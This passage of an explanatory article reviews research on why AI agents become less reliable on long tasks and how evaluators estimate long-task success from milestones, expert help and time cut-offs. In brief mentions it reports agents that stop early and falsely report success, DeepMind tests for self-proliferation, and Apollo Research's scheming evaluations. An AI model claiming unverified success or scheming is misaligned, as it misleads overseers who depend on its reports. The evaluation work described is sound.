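When the history contains no errors, any accuracy lost since the first turn comes from the length of the conversation. The smaller models lost accuracy this way, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect. But when the artificial history contained errors, accuracy on turn 100 fell even for the largest models, and it fell further the more errors there were. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this effect, in which past mistakes in the context make new ones more likely. They suggest that it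 happens because language models learn by predicting the most likely continuation of a text. After a long series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

Short tests are poorly suited to detecting this effect. A reliable agent seldom makes a mistake in ten invoices, so an evaluator rarely sees what happens after a mistake. Starting the agent from a prepared midpoint hides the effect even more, because it gives the agent the error-free history that kept the largest models accurate.

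Thinking models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, are largely unaffected by self-conditioning. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier totals, so presumably they added up the words again from the start, which they could do because every word was still in the conversation. An agent that has written 5,000 lines of code cannot easily derive them again at every step, so this result may not carry over to tasks where each step builds on earlier work. The thinking models still became less reliable as turns accumulated when they were given ten words per turn, though the larger ones stayed reliable for longer.

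Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) resembled it, typically because the agent repeated an earlier mistake. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with injected errors, since an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it doesn't know how to do the step.

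### How far thinking models got

In a second test, Sinha and colleagues sent many words in a single turn and searched for the largest number that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six. Among thinking models, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These figures come from one long answer, so they can't be compared with Qwen3-32B's 15 turns of conversation.

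A model could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in parallel, which would make the step count misleading, so the researchers repeated the test with chains of small matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. Models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they managed much longer chains with it.

All of these models date from 2025 and have since had several successors, so the step counts should not be read as current limits. The counts also depend on the kind of step. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou et al., 2025) tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models on three other repetitive tasks. The models had to move every letter of a string one place along the alphabet, add two N-digit numbers, and multiply strings of Pauli operators, which are small matrices from quantum mechanics.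 Multiplying these matrices requires following a fixed multiplication table and keeping track of an overall factor. The models had no calculator or code, and an answer counted only if every position was right.

In all 19 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell faster with N than the exponential decline expected if errors were independent. Success stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then collapsed, falling below 50% at lengths from 7 to 344. GPT-5, which added over 2,100 numbers in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, therefore fell below 50% at 344 letters or fewer, although each of these prompts contained ten problems.

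Hou and colleagues describe the curves with the formula

success = exp(−β₀ · N · α^(N−1))

where β₀ is the error rate on a single step and α measures how quickly that rate grows with the length of the task. With α equal to 1, errors are independent. The fitted values of α ran from 1.003 to 1.10. Such small departures from 1 are invisible in a short test. Take β₀ as 0.002 and α as 1.01, values chosen for illustration:

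| Steps | Success if errors are independent | Success with α = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 82% | 59% |
| 200 | 67% | 5.5% |

Several other formulas fit the data about as well, so this one deserves little weight. The length at which success collapses barely depends on the choice of formula. The collapse is also too steep to come from the mixture of constant-hazard tasks that made METR's data ambiguous, because such a mixture flattens the curve.

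The pass-or-fail scores don't show where in the string the errors occur. A model might make more mistakes towards the end of a long string, or it might work less carefully throughout because the string is long. In the second case, an evaluator would learn more from the first ten steps of a 200-step task than from a separate ten-step task.

### Losing the place and forgetting

Newer open models can accept much longer texts, but they still lose accuracy on long, repetitive work when they answer without reasoning. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) begins with an example much like the 400 invoices, in which an agent reconciles a 20,000-line invoice export against purchase orders. In the paper's test, a model must process every record in a long document in order. The records contain arithmetic problems, short lists of identifiers to sort, words to look up or tables to rearrange.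 The document and the model's output each make up roughly half of the total length, which ranges from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each of seven open models processed 240 documents at every length.

Averaged over the models, the share of correct records fell by 62.8% in relative terms from the shortest documents to the longest. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 91% to 55%. It completed 17.1% of the longest documents without an error, and four of the seven models had no error-free documents at that length. Scores on the short documents also did not reliably show how the models would rank on the long ones. Falcon-H1 and Nemotron 3 Super got 72% and 71% of records right on the short documents, but 4% and 14% on the longest.

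Much of the drop in accuracy came from models losing track of which record they were on. They often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong identifiers, so they could still sort but were no longer working on the right records. On the longest documents, removing the record numbers cut accuracy by about two thirds in the sorting and lookup tasks. The scoring exaggerates this effect somewhat, because one skipped record in an unnumbered document makes all the later ones count as wrong.

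An agent with a programming tool could do most of this work with a short script. Willette and colleagues also note that their test involves no planning, choice of tools or recovery from errors. The results apply most directly to work that a model has to read and judge item by item, and they do not cover the leading closed models, which often declined the task or stopped early in pilot runs.

A single accuracy figure can also hide which ability fails. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, in 20 runs, each with a ledger of 400 records sent one per message. For every record, the model had to write the number of records so far, copy a code in capital letters and add two numbers. If the code had appeared earlier, the model had to report a duplicate instead.

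The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps, and its error rate on copying and adding stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% per step, although Serval's margins of error allow for a moderate rise. In duplicate detection, however, the chance of a first error rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second, and another set of runs on a different machine gave almost the same result.

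In the second half, the model missed only 4 of 100 duplicates of codes it had seen 5 or 40 records earlier, no worse than in the first half. But it missed 28 of 160 duplicates of codes from 150 or 300 records earlier. It also flagged 39 new codes as duplicates, compared with one in the first half. A ten-record test cannot contain a duplicate from 150 records back, however many times the evaluator runs it. Such a test would not show whether a model catches an invoice that a supplier sends again four months later.

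Serval also raised the model's own count in the conversation by ten. In all 20 runs the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. This differs from self-conditioning because each new count was correct given the one before it, so Sinha and colleagues' scoring would have marked all of those steps as right. An early error can do harm by raising the rate of new errors or by persisting unnoticed in everything that depends on it.

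Larger models stayed accurate for longer. After the 173rd record, Qwen3-8B made at least one error in duplicate detection in all 20 runs, while Qwen3-32B made none in 18 of 20. Serval tested only one family of models, on an artificial ledger and with thinking off, so its exact error rates are weak evidence about current agents.

### Extending tasks for agents

The experiments so far repeat steps that require no decisions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* applies the same method to agents that use websites, operate a computer through typed commands, query databases or control simulated robot arms. Its benchmark, HORIZON, measures length by the number of steps a task requires, which is eight for one shopping task.

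HORIZON lengthens tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts necessary steps into an existing task, such as a permission check before the agent may change a file. Breadth extension combines several separate tasks into one. In one combined web task, the agent had to summarise customers' opinions of a brush, find the cost of the latest cancelled order and find the cost of the latest pending one. Combining tasks can also add work beyond the tasks themselves, because the agent has to switch between them and remember which are finished.

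The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. In all four domains, success held up or declined gradually for small extensions and then dropped sharply. Web agents collapsed after very small extensions, while operating-system and database agents kept moderate success rates through larger ones. After the drop, the two models scored similarly in every domain except robotics, so a test made only of very long tasks would also have distinguished them poorly.

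The robot tasks showed the steepest fall:

| Model | Shortest tasks | Second length | Third length | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |

For comparison, if subtasks were independent, an agent that completes one 93% of the time would complete four 74% of the time. But all eight rates in the table are multiples of 1/27, so each probably comes from only 27 attempts, as nine tasks run three times would give. The model also had to write its whole plan before the simulator executed it. An agent that could look at the cubes after each move might have noticed a dropped one and picked it up. The fall in success rates therefore shows how quickly these models get worse at planning in advance as the task gets longer, but it provides little evidence about their ability to adapt.

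Performance does not always collapse this way when agents act in simulated environments. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), another test of such agents, compared the shortest and longest tasks within each scenario. Average goal completion fell by 1.5 to 30.1 percentage points across the four models, and the decline within scenarios was not always steady.

HORIZON's curves have other limitations. For the web and operating-system tasks, the researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a baseline run. This ensures that the short versions are within the model's reach, but the model may have solved some of them by luck, which would exaggerate the fall on the extended versions. The researchers also describe the task sets as nested, so that the set at each length contains all the shorter tasks plus some longer ones. If they calculated scores over nested sets, the easy tasks would raise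 the averages and make the fall look smaller than it is. They can hardly have calculated the robot scores this way, because a set that kept the nearly always solved tasks would not fall to 4%. Finally, both models date from 2025, and one is the small version of its generation, so the breaking points are probably out of date even if the shape of the curves is not.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* also asks why agents fail. It sorts failures into seven categories:

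- disturbances in the environment that the agent doesn't notice
- misunderstood instructions
- false assumptions
- planning errors
- catastrophic forgetting, where the agent ignores an earlier instruction
- the accumulation of earlier errors
- memory limits, where information has dropped out of the model's context

One web run illustrates accumulated error. The agent had to report the total of a cancelled order, but it kept leaving the orders page to look at video games. At step 32 it read the correct total, $365.42, and planned to report it after visiting the video games section. It was still there at the 60-step limit.

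The researchers conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the falling success rates. Their main breakdown groups failures by domain rather than by length. Forgetting, memory limits and false assumptions together account for 27.5% of failures in that breakdown, so memory problems are not dominant overall, though their share may differ on the longest tasks.

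A language model sorted the failed runs into seven categories, and the researchers checked it against human judgement on 40 of them. Two human annotators scored 0.61 with each other, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and the model scored 0.84 against one human. The higher score may mean only that the model had learned one person's way of reading the categories. Forty runs also average only about six per category, too few to tell whether the model is reliable on the rarer ones.

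More recent models still do much worse when they receive separate tasks together. *AOS-Bench* (2026) gave agents thirty tasks at once and six hours to complete them, and ran each agent three times. Success rates ranged from 0% to 63%, compared with 56% to 72% when the agents received tasks singly. Anthropic's Opus started all 90 of its tasks and finished 88, though not all correctly. The agents based on GLM and DeepSeek, two Chinese models, had each solved 64% of the single tasks. On the full workload, they worked on one task at a time and ran out of time with 76 and 82 of their 90 tasks never started. A longer limit would presumably have helped them, but the problem was not visible in their single-task scores.

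Kimi K3 finished 30, 6 and 30 tasks in three identical runs, so one run would have been a poor guide to its usual performance. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports more generally that as tasks get longer, success on a single attempt becomes a worse guide to how consistently an agent succeeds.

### Whether checking, voting and better harnesses remove the effect

If a simple change to the agent eliminated these losses, a short test would again be a fair guide to performance on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues tried three such changes on the running sum. First, they told models to check their previous total before each turn. This helped the Gemma models early on, but the checks used so much text that the models ran out of context sooner, and their performance then collapsed. Checking made almost no difference to the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes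 during the check. Second, they took a majority vote among several answers to each turn, using as many tokens as written reasoning would have used, and this helped only slightly. Voting removes errors that differ from one answer to the next, but not errors that most of the answers share.

The third change worked much better. The researchers deleted all but the most recent turns from the conversation, and the models lasted longer the fewer turns they could see. This suits a running sum because the model needs only the last total. It would work poorly for the invoice job, where the reviewer's correction came hundreds of invoices earlier. Restarting an agent doesn't necessarily clear its history either. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes an automated research system that resumes each agent in its old conversation after a restart. Because the agent had already decided to stop in that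 conversation, further computation largely repeats the decision.

Hou and colleagues split the Pauli multiplication into two or three parts, had the model solve each in a fresh prompt, and then had it combine the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length at which success fell to 50% rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often made mistakes when combining correct partial results, and with three parts it divided only 76% of the problems faithfully. Splitting a task thus removes some of the difficulty of length but adds the difficulty of dividing the task and combining the results, and a test of one part does not measure either difficulty.

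Reminders can help if they are exact. Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, which made the model lose count in 15 of 20 runs of 200 records. When Serval also inserted a reminder of the true count just before each record, the model never lost count. Neutral text of the same length did not help (19 of 20 runs failed), and a single reminder after the first error had mixed results. But the experimenter supplied the correct count, and a working agent would need another reliable source for it. Text that looks helpful can also cause errors. When Serval repeated the rules before every record, the model made an error in duplicate detection within 25 records in all eight runs on the main machine. Harnesses routinely insert instructions, retrieved documents and stored notes, so an evaluator should not assume that a harness that helps on short tasks will help on long ones.

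*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic of these tests and provides the clearest evidence that checking can work. Agents built a small web server that stores and retrieves records, then received up to 100 successive requests to change it. Each request combined five changes, such as adding a field or renaming or deleting a type of record. After every request, an automatic test suite checked the whole server. The researchers counted how many turns, including the initial build, the agent completed before it failed. They combined seven open models with six harnesses and ran each combination on 20 projects. The steps are not identical, because the program grows to as much as 6,000 lines and later changes are harder to fit in. But the instructions contained everything the agent needed to pass each test at the first attempt.

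Without feedback, the best combination of model and harness lasted an average of 6.2 turns. The researchers then told the models which tests had failed and how, and allowed two more attempts at each request. All 26 combinations improved. GLM-5 in the OpenCode harness went from 4.5 turns to 57. The content of the feedback mattered more than the chance to try again. With the same number of attempts, GLM-5 lasted 10.7 turns when the researchers told it only that something had failed. Allowing more attempts helped the stronger models up to about the fifth, after which the gains levelled off.

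This is a large improvement, but it depended on feedback from an outside test suite that had the correct answers, whereas Sinha and colleagues' models had to check their own work. For real jobs without such a suite, the results without feedback are more relevant. A shortened task can understate an agent's ability by omitting a reviewer who would have caught its mistakes, or overstate it by including a flawless automatic checker that the real job lacks. Even with detailed feedback, the best average was well short of 100 requests.

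The harness mattered almost as much as the feedback. With retries, GLM-5 averaged 57 turns in OpenCode but 15 in Mini-SWE, a simpler harness. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 33 turns in Mini-SWE, though its lead over GLM-5 there could be chance. Without feedback, GLM-5 had done slightly better in Mini-SWE than in OpenCode, so a test of only the first few turns would have favored the harness that did worse with retries. Sobal and colleagues could not afford to test the leading closed models, since a single combination would have cost about $22,700 at GPT-5.5's prices.

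Some failures were unrelated to programming. Another harness, OpenHands, stops an agent that sends the same message four times in a row. In these long sessions, the resulting error stayed in the conversation and made every later request fail, which ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 projects. Several agents also accidentally shut down their own harness while trying to restart the server, despite an instruction on how to avoid this. A test that ends after one request gives such faults little chance to appear and cannot measure how much later work they destroy.

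## Estimating success on a long task from its parts

Running a long task in full gives an evaluator little information if the agent rarely completes it. An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of failing all of 100 runs, which would make it look the same as an agent that can never do the task. Safety evaluators often face this problem because they want to know how close an agent is to doing something it can hardly do yet. Some therefore divide the task into parts that the agent completes more often, measure its success on each part, and calculate a success rate for the whole.

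### Multiplying milestones

A milestone is a point that every successful run has to pass, in a fixed order. In the milestone method, the evaluator starts the agent as if it had just passed one milestone, runs it many times, and records how often it reaches the next. The estimate for the whole task is the product of these rates:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing the second milestone once the agent has passed the first.

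Suppose an agent has to collect a company's invoices, reconcile them and file a tax return, and it manages these parts 50%, 20% and 10% of the time. The product is 1%. In 100 runs of the whole task, about 50 get as far as the reconciliation, ten get as far as the tax return and one succeeds. The evaluator sees only ten attempts at the hardest part, and has a 37% chance of seeing no success at all. If the evaluator instead runs each part 100 times, every part gets 100 attempts. With N runs, the standard errors of the two estimates are approximately

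whole runs: √(p(1 − p)/N) = 1.0 percentage point

milestones: p × √(Σ(1/pᵢ − 1)/N) = 0.37 percentage points

where p is the success rate on the whole task and pᵢ the rate on part i. Matching the milestone estimate's precision would take about 700 whole runs. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, prove that with the same number of runs per part, the milestone estimate is never the noisier of the two.

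Each rate already depends on the agent having passed the part before, so the formula holds even if the parts are not independent. It does require every successful run to pass the milestones in the given order, and the agent to start each part from the kind of state it would have reached by itself. Evaluators create these starting states either by writing a correct solution to the earlier parts or by picking at random from the agent's own successful runs.

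### The first use on dangerous capabilities

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method for agents in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They tested the company's Gemini models for abilities such as hacking and self-proliferation, which includes setting up infrastructure and acquiring resources without human help. They first had the agent attempt each task from start to finish. If it never succeeded, they started it from milestones within the task. When it could not get past a milestone, an expert helped it, and they recorded how much help it needed.

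One task required the agent to implement a research paper in four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published upper limit on the chance of completing the task was below one in 2,700. The calculation initially assumed that every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely, and the true rate had a 97.5% probability of falling below the limit.

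By the same calculation, 40 failures on the whole task would have given an upper limit of about one in 12. The limit from the milestones is more than 200 times lower, although the agent succeeded at nothing in either case. The difference comes from assuming that the agent must pass all four milestones and that its success rates from the prepared starting points also apply in a real run.

The limit also applies only to a single attempt, while a deployed agent might try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same 40 failures to calculate how many tries at individual milestones an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 185 tries if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps every milestone it has passed, because it then needs one success at each milestone instead of four in a row. Both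 figures assume that the agent never does better at a milestone than it did from the evaluator's starting point, whatever it has learned in the meantime. The 40 runs do not test this assumption.

### Counting an expert's help

In the expert-help method, the agent proposes several possible next actions at each step. The evaluator sorts them by the probability the model gave them, and an expert picks the first one on the list that would make progress. Picking the i-th action adds log₂(i(i + 1)) bits to the agent's total, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. If the total is B bits, the estimated success rate is 2^(−B), which is the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the steps.

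For example, suppose a task takes three steps, and the expert picks the first action at each of the first two steps and the third action at the last. These choices take 1, 1 and 3.58 bits, so the estimated chance of success is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or about 2%.

The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on were chosen because they add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over places on the list. But the first action has a weight of 1/2, so it always counts as one bit of help, even if the agent would have taken it without any. An agent that needs no help for ten steps therefore gets an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024.

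### Both methods against measured success

Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on tasks that agents could complete often enough for the estimates to be checked directly. They used ten small tasks, such as following a trail of puzzles through a set of folders, with two to eight milestones each. GPT-4o attempted six, and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted four. Every part of a task depended on the one before, which should have favored the milestone method. They ran each whole task 100 times and each milestone 100 times, starting later milestones from the agent's own successful runs. In the table, a whole run counts as a success if its final answer was right.

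| Task | Measured success | Milestone estimate | Expert-help estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace problem | 25% | 18% | 0.0% |
| Fibonacci calculations | 29% | 25% | 1.7% |
| Debug a program | 40% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 48% | 32% | 1.7% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 67% | 13.8% |
| Scavenger hunt in folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
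| Freon volume problem | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Food sales analysis | 95% | 77% | 5.5% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

Every estimate was below the measured rate. On seven tasks, the measured rate was above the top of the milestone method's 97.5% interval, though on two of them (the marathon and Collatz problems) it was only just above, which could be due to chance with 100 runs. The largest gaps were 40 percentage points on the scavenger hunt and 35 on the freon problem. The script task result is the most worrying for safety work, because the method is meant for estimating rare successes and its estimate there was about 30 times too low.

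The milestone estimates differed from the measured success rates mainly because agents found other ways to the answer. When the researchers counted a run as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate result correctly and in order, the estimate agreed with the measured rate on nine of the ten tasks. Under that rule the scavenger hunt's success rate was 46% instead of 79%, so in about a third of runs the agent got the right final answer without following the expected route. Larger jobs usually have more routes. A programmer can fix the bugs in a big program in many orders, and any fixed list of milestones excludes most of them. Creating a Bitcoin wallet, which Phuong and colleagues also tested, fits the method better because it is hard to generate an address before creating the wallet, or to create the wallet before downloading the software.

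The script task was the exception even under strict grading, though its strict success rate of 1% rests on one successful run. Only seven of 100 runs had passed its first milestone, and their solutions were poor starting points for the second. When the researchers reran the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose about 40-fold, from 0.1% to 4.3%.

The expert-help estimates were much worse. On the doubling task, where the agent had to submit 1, then 2, then 4 and so on, it succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%. The formula gives that number when the expert picks the first action eight times. The estimates also ranked some tasks in the wrong order. The agent solved the freon problem in 91% of runs and the script task in 3%, yet the freon problem got the lower estimate. The researchers used only three guided runs per task and left out the ones that failed,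 but leaving out failures can only raise the estimates, so it doesn't explain why the doubling estimate was so low.

Adjusting the conversion from bits to probability would not solve this. Højmark and colleagues point out that an evaluator can add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", until it requires as many bits as a hard one. The task is still easy, so the same number of bits would correspond to two very different success rates. This objection does not depend on the model, so it applies as much to current agents as to those of 2024.

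### When the agent has to build on its own work

Højmark and colleagues started later parts from the agent's own work, so their estimates included any damage the agent had done in earlier parts. If an evaluator starts every part from a correct solution, the estimate leaves out that damage and may be too high. Recent software benchmarks show that this error can be large.

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, assembled 100 chains of related bugs from the histories of 54 Python projects, nearly all of them three bugs long. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with three ways of managing the agent's context. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each bug started from a codebase with correct fixes for all the earlier ones, but only 36.5% when they worked through the chain on their own modified code.

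The share of complete chains fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. The 20.0% is in effect a milestone estimate, since it counts a chain as complete when the agent fixes every bug, each from a correct start. The 17.0% is the measured success rate. The milestone method would therefore have overestimated success by a factor of about 1.2, a far smaller error than one would expect from the per-bug figures. In the sequential condition, agents fixed the third bug in about 22% of chains and completed 17%, so they seldom fixed a third bug after failing an earlier one. Most of the per-bug loss therefore occurred in chains that had already failed, and those failures do not affect a milestone estimate.

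A chain of three bugs is short, though. If each bug after the first reduced the success rate by the same proportion, the estimate for a chain of 15 would be off by a factor of about three.

Jin and colleagues also traced how mistakes on one bug affected later ones. In runs that kept the full conversation history, agents failed 663 later bugs, and in 318 of these cases the same agent had fixed the bug when it started from correct code. They attribute these 318 failures to earlier mistakes. When they could trace the cause to a particular file, it was usually a change the agent had failed to make earlier. But agents are inconsistent, so an agent with an even chance of fixing every bug would fix about half of the bugs it had failed if it started from correct code, even if earlier mistakes did no damage. The success rates by position are better evidence. Starting from correct code, GPT-5.5 fixed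 61%, 70% and 76% of first, second and third bugs, so the later bugs were no harder. Working on its own code, it fixed 63%, 41% and 28%. The benchmark may cause some of this decline, because a later test can depend on changes that the earlier bug report didn't specify.

Scores that give partial credit cannot go into the formula. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the source of the contrast between roughly 80% from correct starts and 38% in continuous work, uses such a score. It combines how many of the required new tests the agent makes pass with how much of the change it causes is improvement instead of breakage. No agent fully completed more than 13.4% of milestones in continuous work. Agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but they also kept breaking things that had worked. A milestone that checks only the new feature would miss this breakage. Each milestone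 in the benchmark has about 17 tests of new behavior and over 6,000 of existing behavior.

### Comparing the estimate with the whole run

A low success rate on a long chain does not by itself show that length makes the work harder. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models 69 software projects of five to 15 steps each, with two to four hours per step and every step starting from the agent's own code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the projects were never completed by any model. The projects average about eight steps, so if all steps were equally hard, a model that passed each one independently 82% of the time would get about the same result. Every step has a reference solution, so evaluators could also start each step from correct code and measure how much of the failure is explained by multiplying the steps' success rates together.

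Peng and colleagues propose making this comparison routine, with a quantity they call the horizon residual:

residual = ln(expected success / observed success)

The expected rate is the product of the success rates on the parts, and the observed rate comes from whole runs. An agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes them only 10% of the time, the residual is 1.41. The ChainSWE figures, averaged over models, give a residual of about 0.16. The freon problem gives −0.49 because the agent did better than expected from its milestones. The sign shows whether the estimate from the parts was too high or too low, but not why. None of the nine studies that Peng and colleagues compared carried out the full procedure, which also includes fixing the division into parts in advance and checking whether another reasonable division changes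 the answer.

One reason to try several divisions is that the list of milestones supplies part of the plan the agent would otherwise have to make. An agent that starts at the second of three milestones doesn't have to work out how many there are, which comes next, or when each is finished, because the evaluator checks that. This help is valuable, since Zeng and colleagues found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. Even the continuous condition in SWE-Milestone provides some of this help, because a planner outside the agent releases each task only when the tasks it depends on are complete. Peng and colleagues suggest running one version that gives the agent the stages and another that gives it only the goal.

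Testing parts separately can also allow a more generous budget than a whole run, where time spent on the first part is no longer available for the third. Højmark and colleagues avoided this by recording how many messages each successful run had left and starting the next part with that number.

Causes that several parts share can instead make the estimate too low. Suppose a server blocks downloads in half of all runs, and each of three parts succeeds exactly when downloads work. An evaluator who tests the parts separately finds a 50% success rate for each and multiplies them to get 12.5%, but the agent completes the whole task half the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a similar case with two milestones to show that a limit on the average success rate at each milestone does not limit the success rate on the whole task. Starting each part from the agent's own successful runs helps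 only if the shared cause carries over, for example because the evaluator restores the same server along with the files.

### Predicting a long task from simpler tests

Another approach tests basic abilities that a long task may require, instead of dividing the task into parts. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues hypothesize that long autonomous work depends on abilities including persistence, dexterity and adaptability. They wrote programs that generate simple tests of these abilities and compared models' results with their scores on SWE-Bench, a benchmark in which each task is to fix one reported problem in a real software project. A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-Bench, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and three other tests had correlations above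 0.8. One test of about ten steps correlated strongly with many tests that take hundreds.

Brown and colleagues call these results preliminary. Their predictions of SWE-Bench scores were correct but had large error bars, and they propose testing more models. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.95 across five models is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.4 to almost 1. With 20 models, the range narrows to 0.88 to 0.98. Newer models also tend to be better at nearly everything, so two tests can correlate strongly across generations of models without measuring the same ability.

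SWE-Bench is also a weak stand-in for long work, because each problem starts from a clean copy of the project. Of the seven models in ChainSWE, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder version, and GPT-5.4-nano scored lowest, 12 points behind. But when the agents kept their full history and worked on their own code, GPT-5.4-nano completed 21% of chains and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18%, a difference within the noise for 100 chains.

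Testing the components of an ability separately has had limited success in safety work as well. In May 2024 Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, built tests of what it considered necessary components of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that an AI's developers did not intend. The components were reasoning, during a task, about oneself and about what others know and want. In December it published tests of scheming itself. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two sets and finds that the component tests were of limited use for predicting results on the scheming tests. Apollo describes the analysis as less rigorous than its published papers. Tests of necessary components are better suited to ruling an ability out than to predicting it, since a model can have every component that the evaluators thought of and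 still fail to combine them.

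## Experiments that change how long an agent may work

An evaluator can also keep the whole task but stop the agent early, for example after an hour instead of a day. This can prevent the evaluation from measuring adaptive ability, because an agent needs time to try something, see the result and try something else. If time runs out before the first result comes back, the agent has no chance to adapt to it.

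Researchers can measure the effect of cutting an agent's working time fairly easily by letting it work for the full time and recording its score at each earlier cut-off. The method is slightly imperfect, because an agent that knows it has one hour may pace itself differently from one that knows it has twelve.

### Twelve hours of work on 134 tasks

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is one such experiment, run at ByteDance. Its 134 tasks include analysing scientific data, rewriting large programs, proving theorems in a form that a computer can check, drafting professional documents and playing games. Experts need an estimated 57 hours per task on average. Five models attempted every task three times, with 12 hours per run.

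The agents could get feedback at any time by running tests or simulators in their own workspace. They could also submit their work to a judge, a separate program that scored it against hidden cases and returned a score or a diagnosis, but the harness limited how often they could do this. The harness also scored the work at fixed intervals without showing the agents the result, so the researchers could follow progress between submissions.

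The table gives each model's average score out of 100, counting the best result it had reached on each task by that time.

| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

Stopping every run after two hours would have ranked the five models correctly and captured 70 to 76% of each one's final score. Among models next to each other in the ranking, only the gap between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 narrowed much, from 3.7 points to 1.9. This may be partly because GPT-5.4's servers failed more often after the sixth hour.

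### The average curve

Zhu and colleagues found that each model's average score follows the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time worked and S(t) is the average of the best scores so far. S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches as time goes on. The midpoint t_mid is the time at which the model has reached half of that ceiling. The exponent β sets how sharply the rise is concentrated around the midpoint. With β equal to 1, a model has half its ceiling at the midpoint, two thirds after twice as long and 80% after four times as long. With β equal to 2, it has 80% after twice the midpoint and 94% after four times. This is METR's log-logistic curve turned around, so that it rises with the agent's time instead of falling with the task's length.

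A curve with a ceiling of 54.3 points, a midpoint of 50 minutes and a β of 1.06 comes within 0.3 points of every average published for Claude Opus 4.8 after two to 12 hours of work. On that curve, working for 24 hours instead of 12 would add only about 1.5 points.

To test whether the curve can predict later scores, the researchers fitted it to the first 6.5 hours and compared its predictions with the results from the remaining 5.5. The typical error was below one point for all five models. That is a good result, but the scores did not rise much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only two points between the sixth hour and the twelfth, and a forecast of no further gain would have been off by about 1.3 points. GLM-5.1, which gained 4.5 points, was a harder test. The curve also fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks with four models and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks with two.

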